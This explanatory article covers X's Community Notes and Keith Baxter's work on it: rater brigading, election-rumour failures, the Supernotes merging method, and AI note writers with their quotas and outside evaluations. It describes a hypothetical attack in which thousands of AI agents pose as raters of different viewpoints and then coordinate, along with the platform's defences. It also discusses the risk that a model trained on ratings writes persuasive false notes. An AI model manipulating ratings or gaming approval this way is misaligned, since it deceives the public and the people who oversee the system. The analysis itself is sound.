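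Baxter is torn about this, because it means few people see some of the best notes. "I'd rather see a post and a note than neither at all," he told TED, adding that not everyone agrees. A reader may meet the same false claim somewhere else, with no note attached, and Baxter said seeing many notes had made him more sceptical in general. Slaughter and colleagues point to research that supports the opposite preference, because seeing a false claim can make people more likely to believe it later, even if they doubted it at first. Settling the matter would require measuring beliefs weeks after people saw a note, but Twitter's 2022 surveys measured only their immediate response.

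### Organised raters

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, interviewed Baxter and Coleman at TED and asked about a hard case in which one person runs 5,000 AI agents, some posing as left-wing and some as right-wing. The agents behave normally for months. Then, during an election, they all rate the same misleading note as helpful, and the algorithm counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

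Baxter said that the bridging algorithm stops simpler attacks, in which many people with the same view pile on, and that the team has other defences against more complex ones. Contributors need a verified phone number from a trusted carrier, which makes them more likely to be real people. If several raters have rated notes very similarly in the past, the system may treat them as one person. It can also compare the raters who chose to rate a note with a random sample of raters and treat a large difference as a warning sign. Rater reputation limits the influence of people who rate badly.

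Random samples seem the most useful of these defences against Tang's agents. Agents that imitate different kinds of people would not look alike until they attacked, but their operator can't choose whom X samples. Baxter gave no figures on how often any of the defences catches an attack. He acknowledged that wrong notes sometimes appear, but said they attract attention and quickly get enough "not helpful" ratings to disappear.

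The same process can remove an accurate note. CJR found a case in March 2025 involving Shadow of Ezra, an account that also ran a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The account had posted that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note refuting this reached Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note went back to Needs More Ratings. CJR found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another.

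The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers got the note hidden, since other raters may have disliked it too. Still, hiding a note is easier than getting a false one shown, because opposition from one side is enough. X did not respond to CJR's questions about the campaign. Of the defences Baxter listed, random samples again seem the most relevant, since a Telegram channel can't choose who is in them.

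### Election rumours in 2026

A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026 directly tested Baxter's argument that political opponents can agree on checkable details. Posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had updated the other candidates' totals a minute before his, and he had received 21,870 votes across the two updates. County records showed this, and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles called the claim false.

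*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examined 60 notes on 29 posts about the rumour. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the rumour, but none of the 60 reached Helpful status. They had plenty of ratings, but the raters did not agree. DiResta thinks the system works well on scams, AI-generated images and videos taken out of context, but that when one political side badly wants to believe something, its raters can block the correction.

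Baxter's hope that someone may still write a better note is less convincing after 51 accurate attempts. DiResta's data covers only one rumour, up to June 10, but the evidence against that rumour was unusually clear.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, did a wider count. It looked at posts on X with false claims about the November midterms and found no note on 93.1% of them, as reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts carried a correction. The percentage doesn't separate posts whose notes raters had blocked from posts for which nobody had written a note.

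## Letting AI write notes, and his present role

### Merging notes that failed

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report in *Supernotes* that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. They thought many of the hidden notes contained something useful. Some were too one-sided to win agreement, and in other cases several writers had each supplied part of the context. Their example is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One note pointed out that he had no authority to do this, a second made the same point more rudely, and a third reported that his administration planned to keep medical debt off credit reports. None got enough support to appear. The researchers' program merged the three into one neutral note, called a Supernote.

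Baxter is the third of the paper's four authors and the only one from X. Soham De and Martin Saveski worked at the University of Washington, and Michiel Bakker at Google DeepMind.

The program first gives the proposed notes to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that powers chatbots. The model writes 100 drafts from different selections and orderings of the notes. The program throws out drafts that are argumentative, run over 280 characters or contain links that weren't in the original notes. It then tests the remaining drafts on a jury of simulated raters.

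Each juror represents a real contributor picked at random. A neural network, trained on public ratings, takes in the post, the draft, and the two numbers the bridging algorithm has learned for that contributor's leniency and viewpoint. It estimates how likely the contributor is to call the draft helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the program draws a rating at random using those probabilities. Always taking the most likely rating would make drafts look better than they are. For example, if every juror had a 60% chance of finding a draft helpful, the program would record unanimous support. The program then calculates each draft's note intercept from the simulated ratings, much as X does from real ones, and keeps the draft with the highest intercept.

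On real notes left out of the network's training data, the jury picked the best-scoring note on a post 70% of the time, almost twice as often as random guessing would.

The team then asked 42 people in the United States, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes. Each person judged 12 posts from a pool of 100, without knowing which note was which, and they preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred the jury's choice to a randomly chosen draft 61.5% of the time, so part of the gain comes from the jury's selection rather than from merging the notes.

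The study tested Supernotes under favourable conditions, using 100 posts for which the jury had already predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and pass X's threshold of 0.40. When De and colleagues scored the participants' real ratings with the bridging algorithm, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, higher than the existing notes' 0.24 but still below the threshold. These scores are rough because only about five people rated each Supernote. The participants were also paid, and the program ignored images and video.

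### AI writes, people rate

Supernotes can only be made by merging notes that people have already written. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposed removing that limit by having AI programs research and write notes from scratch. These notes would enter the same pool as human notes, and only people would rate them. Haiwen Li of MIT was the lead author, and the nine authors included all four from the Supernotes paper, as well as Coleman and Brad Miller of the Community Notes team. The group argued that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes, so it could survive a change in who drafts them.

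Li and colleagues named four risks. An LLM optimised for high ratings might write persuasive but false notes, and could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Human writers might lose interest if machines did most of the writing. Notes might all drift towards the same bland style. Volunteers might have too many notes to rate. They suggested remedies such as having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can judge the argument instead of researching everything themselves.

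They also proposed using the ratings to train the AI, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. In the more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects people's judgements of a model's answers and trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Baxter told TED that those people may be a small and unrepresentative group. For Community Notes, he said, the model would learn to write notes likely to win approval from simulated raters who have usually disagreed with each other. This is similar to the Supernotes jury, except that the raters' score is used to train the model instead of to choose among finished drafts.

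Training on ratings makes the first risk more serious, because the people who are supposed to catch false notes are the same people whose approval the model is trained to win. Requiring agreement across viewpoints does little to stop a plausible error that nobody is inclined to doubt. Li and colleagues also expected that a model trained only to maximise its score would settle on safe, bland notes, so they suggested rewarding new approaches too.

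### Opening the system to outside programs

X announced the AI Note Writer API, an interface that lets outside programs propose notes, on July 1, 2025, with the promise "Humans still in charge", The Week (2025) reported. Coleman explained in a statement quoted by Beebom that people tend to check highly visible posts, while machines could write notes on far more posts. Baxter told TED that the idea was a little crazy but fit the project, since anyone could already write notes by hand. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young (2025) thanked Baxter and Coleman for their support in building one of the first AI writers.

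The API admitted its first writer on September 2, 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain the rules. A new program must first pass three checks on its 50 most recent notes:

- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- A classifier must clear at least 98% of them of harassment or abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may fall below the bottom twentieth.

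Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published a note for rating. Only five failed on ClaimOpinion. Most of the others either never submitted 50 notes or passed but never published anything.

The API gives accepted programs four lists of posts, called feeds. A post enters a feed when users request a note or otherwise show doubt, such as by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. The requesters' track records also affect whether a post enters a feed.

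| Feed | Posts per day | Signal needed | Median age of posts | Share of posts with Helpful human notes that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect sign of doubt | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

The XXL feed gives a program the best chance of writing a note early, but most posts in that feed don't need one. Every program can use the Small feed. To use the XXL feed, a program must have at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over the past 90 days, among other conditions.

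A quota limits how many notes each program can submit. It depends mainly on the hit rate:

`hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) ÷ all notes counted`

Suppose a program has 100 notes that count, of which 15 are Helpful, 5 are Not Helpful and 80 are undecided. Its hit rate is (15 − 5) ÷ 100, or 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 15% allows 200 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

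The API calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the past 14 days, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that a program isn't penalized for writing on posts few people see. If at least eight of a program's last ten decided notes were Not Helpful, its limit drops to two notes a day.

This is a demanding standard. Human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful on notes with enough ratings to judge, so their hit rate, the difference between the two, is 1.4%. A program with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

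The quota discourages spam, but it also penalises accurate notes that one side blocks, because those notes count as undecided. A program that had written the 51 accurate notes about the Los Angeles vote count would have had a hit rate no better than zero on them. A program is therefore more likely to keep a high quota if it avoids such subjects.

### The team's own writer

The Community Notes team also built the Community Writer, a program that uses the API. Baxter is the second of six authors on the paper describing it, after Miller and before Jiansong Chao, Coleman, Sophie Hilgard and Daniel Ortiz. Baxter and his co-authors don't specify who built which part.

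The program first uses a Notable Post Model to predict which posts are likely to end up with a Helpful note, based on the post's text, how people are engaging with it and the author's history with notes. It starts with the posts most likely to get one. Two versions of Grok then research each post and write up to three drafts each. One is the ordinary Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has had further training on what people found helpful in past notes, which puts into practice the 2025 idea of learning from community feedback. Miller and colleagues give little detail about the training method.

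ClaimOpinion chooses the best draft from each version, and other models check it for reasons to reject it. One predicts whether raters will find it helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures to avoid repeating mistakes. For posts with images or video, a third examines screenshots of the post and the note's sources. If a draft claims that a video is old, its source must show the same video.

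After submitting a note, the program checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. It can do this after only three ratings if the prediction is certain enough. Deleted notes still count towards the quota, so the program can't improve its hit rate by deleting likely failures.

This filtering removes most of the posts in the XXL feed. Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, the feed contained 682,889 posts. The Notable Post Model let through 116,649, and Grok drafted notes on 76,787 of them. The program submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and 946 of those posts got a Helpful note from it. Before the first filter, the feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote Helpful notes, and afterwards it included only 55.8%.

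Over the same four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using 22% of the ratings. Its share of ratings was lower partly because it deleted some notes early, and a deleted note stops collecting ratings. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, and the Community Writer did not delete its own, its note came first 60% of the time.

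Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI writing adds to human writing. The 30% shows that people still cover posts the programs miss. The 42% is weaker evidence, because people might have written notes on many of those posts if AI programs had not done so first. Helpful notes per day from all writers rose by 86% between early September 2025 and September 2026, but other changes at X during that year may have contributed.

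Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the cost of running different AI writers or for the feeds they used. They also compared their program with all the others combined, so the results don't show whether it beats the best of them.

### What outsiders found

The most careful outside test is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Both had worked with Baxter on the 2025 proposal, and they thank him for discussions, but they built and ran their own AI writer. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

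A smaller share of the AI notes became Helpful, 13.07% compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The AI could write only after users had flagged a post, so people often wrote their notes first and collected more ratings, with a median of 51 per note compared with 22 for the AI. The bridging algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in how many passed the threshold was not statistically significant.

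Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage was similar on the left. Among right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01, so the finding that AI notes do better "across the political spectrum" depends mostly on the left and centre. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which Coleman told TED had surged during the conflict with Iran.

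Raters also marked AI notes as unnecessary more often, in 36.6% of critical ratings against 25.7% for human notes. The program often took jokes, satire or opinions literally. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found the same complaint in a study of several AI writers. AI looks much better in the study's main result, where 88.8% of AI notes that reached a verdict were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones. However, this measure leaves out undecided notes. Li and Bakker's raw figures give 92% for their AI and 81% for people on the same measure, although the AI had the lower share of Helpful notes overall.

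Human raters don't stop every mistake from spreading. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. It never got approval, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the claim and later deleted the post, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

The team has since tried bringing people in earlier. In collaborative notes, a pilot that began in February 2026, Grok writes the first draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. Coleman told TED that these corrections can also serve as training data. He hopes to bring the same process to the API if it works, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

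### Who controls the AI writers

A few AI programs were soon writing a large share of the notes. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that one AI account had written 1,143 notes since September 1, of which 174 were Helpful, more than any person had. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, close to the 52% that Miller and colleagues reported for their own program in June.

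Indicator described the people behind the AI accounts as hobbyists and researchers. But DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six dominant accounts. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and its public code lists them.

X's parent company therefore makes the chatbot that writes about half of the visible notes on its platform. The team responds that the Community Writer gets posts and submits notes through the same public API as everyone else, under the same entry checks and quota. Its code is public, and its notes appear only if human raters approve them.

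This is a good answer to the worry that X could push through notes that people reject, but a less complete answer to whether outsiders can compete. X forbids developers from using its API or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, while CN Grok is a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data. DiResta, who built her bot to answer election rumours, found that it needed paid access to the API or to Grok to read officials' explanations on X.

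Raters also cannot control which posts the Community Writer skips. People can write notes on those posts, and because the accounts and notes are public, outsiders can check whether the program avoids posts by Musk or about his companies.

### Baxter's position in 2026

The September 2026 paper lists Baxter and his five co-authors under "Community Notes, SpaceXAI". The name reflects changes in who owns X. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and he later moved xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. Months after that move, on October 4, Musk said the AI unit would become SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026; Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

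Baxter's job seems to have changed little. No public source gives a newer title than the one on his 2024 Devcon page, or reports that he has left Community Notes.
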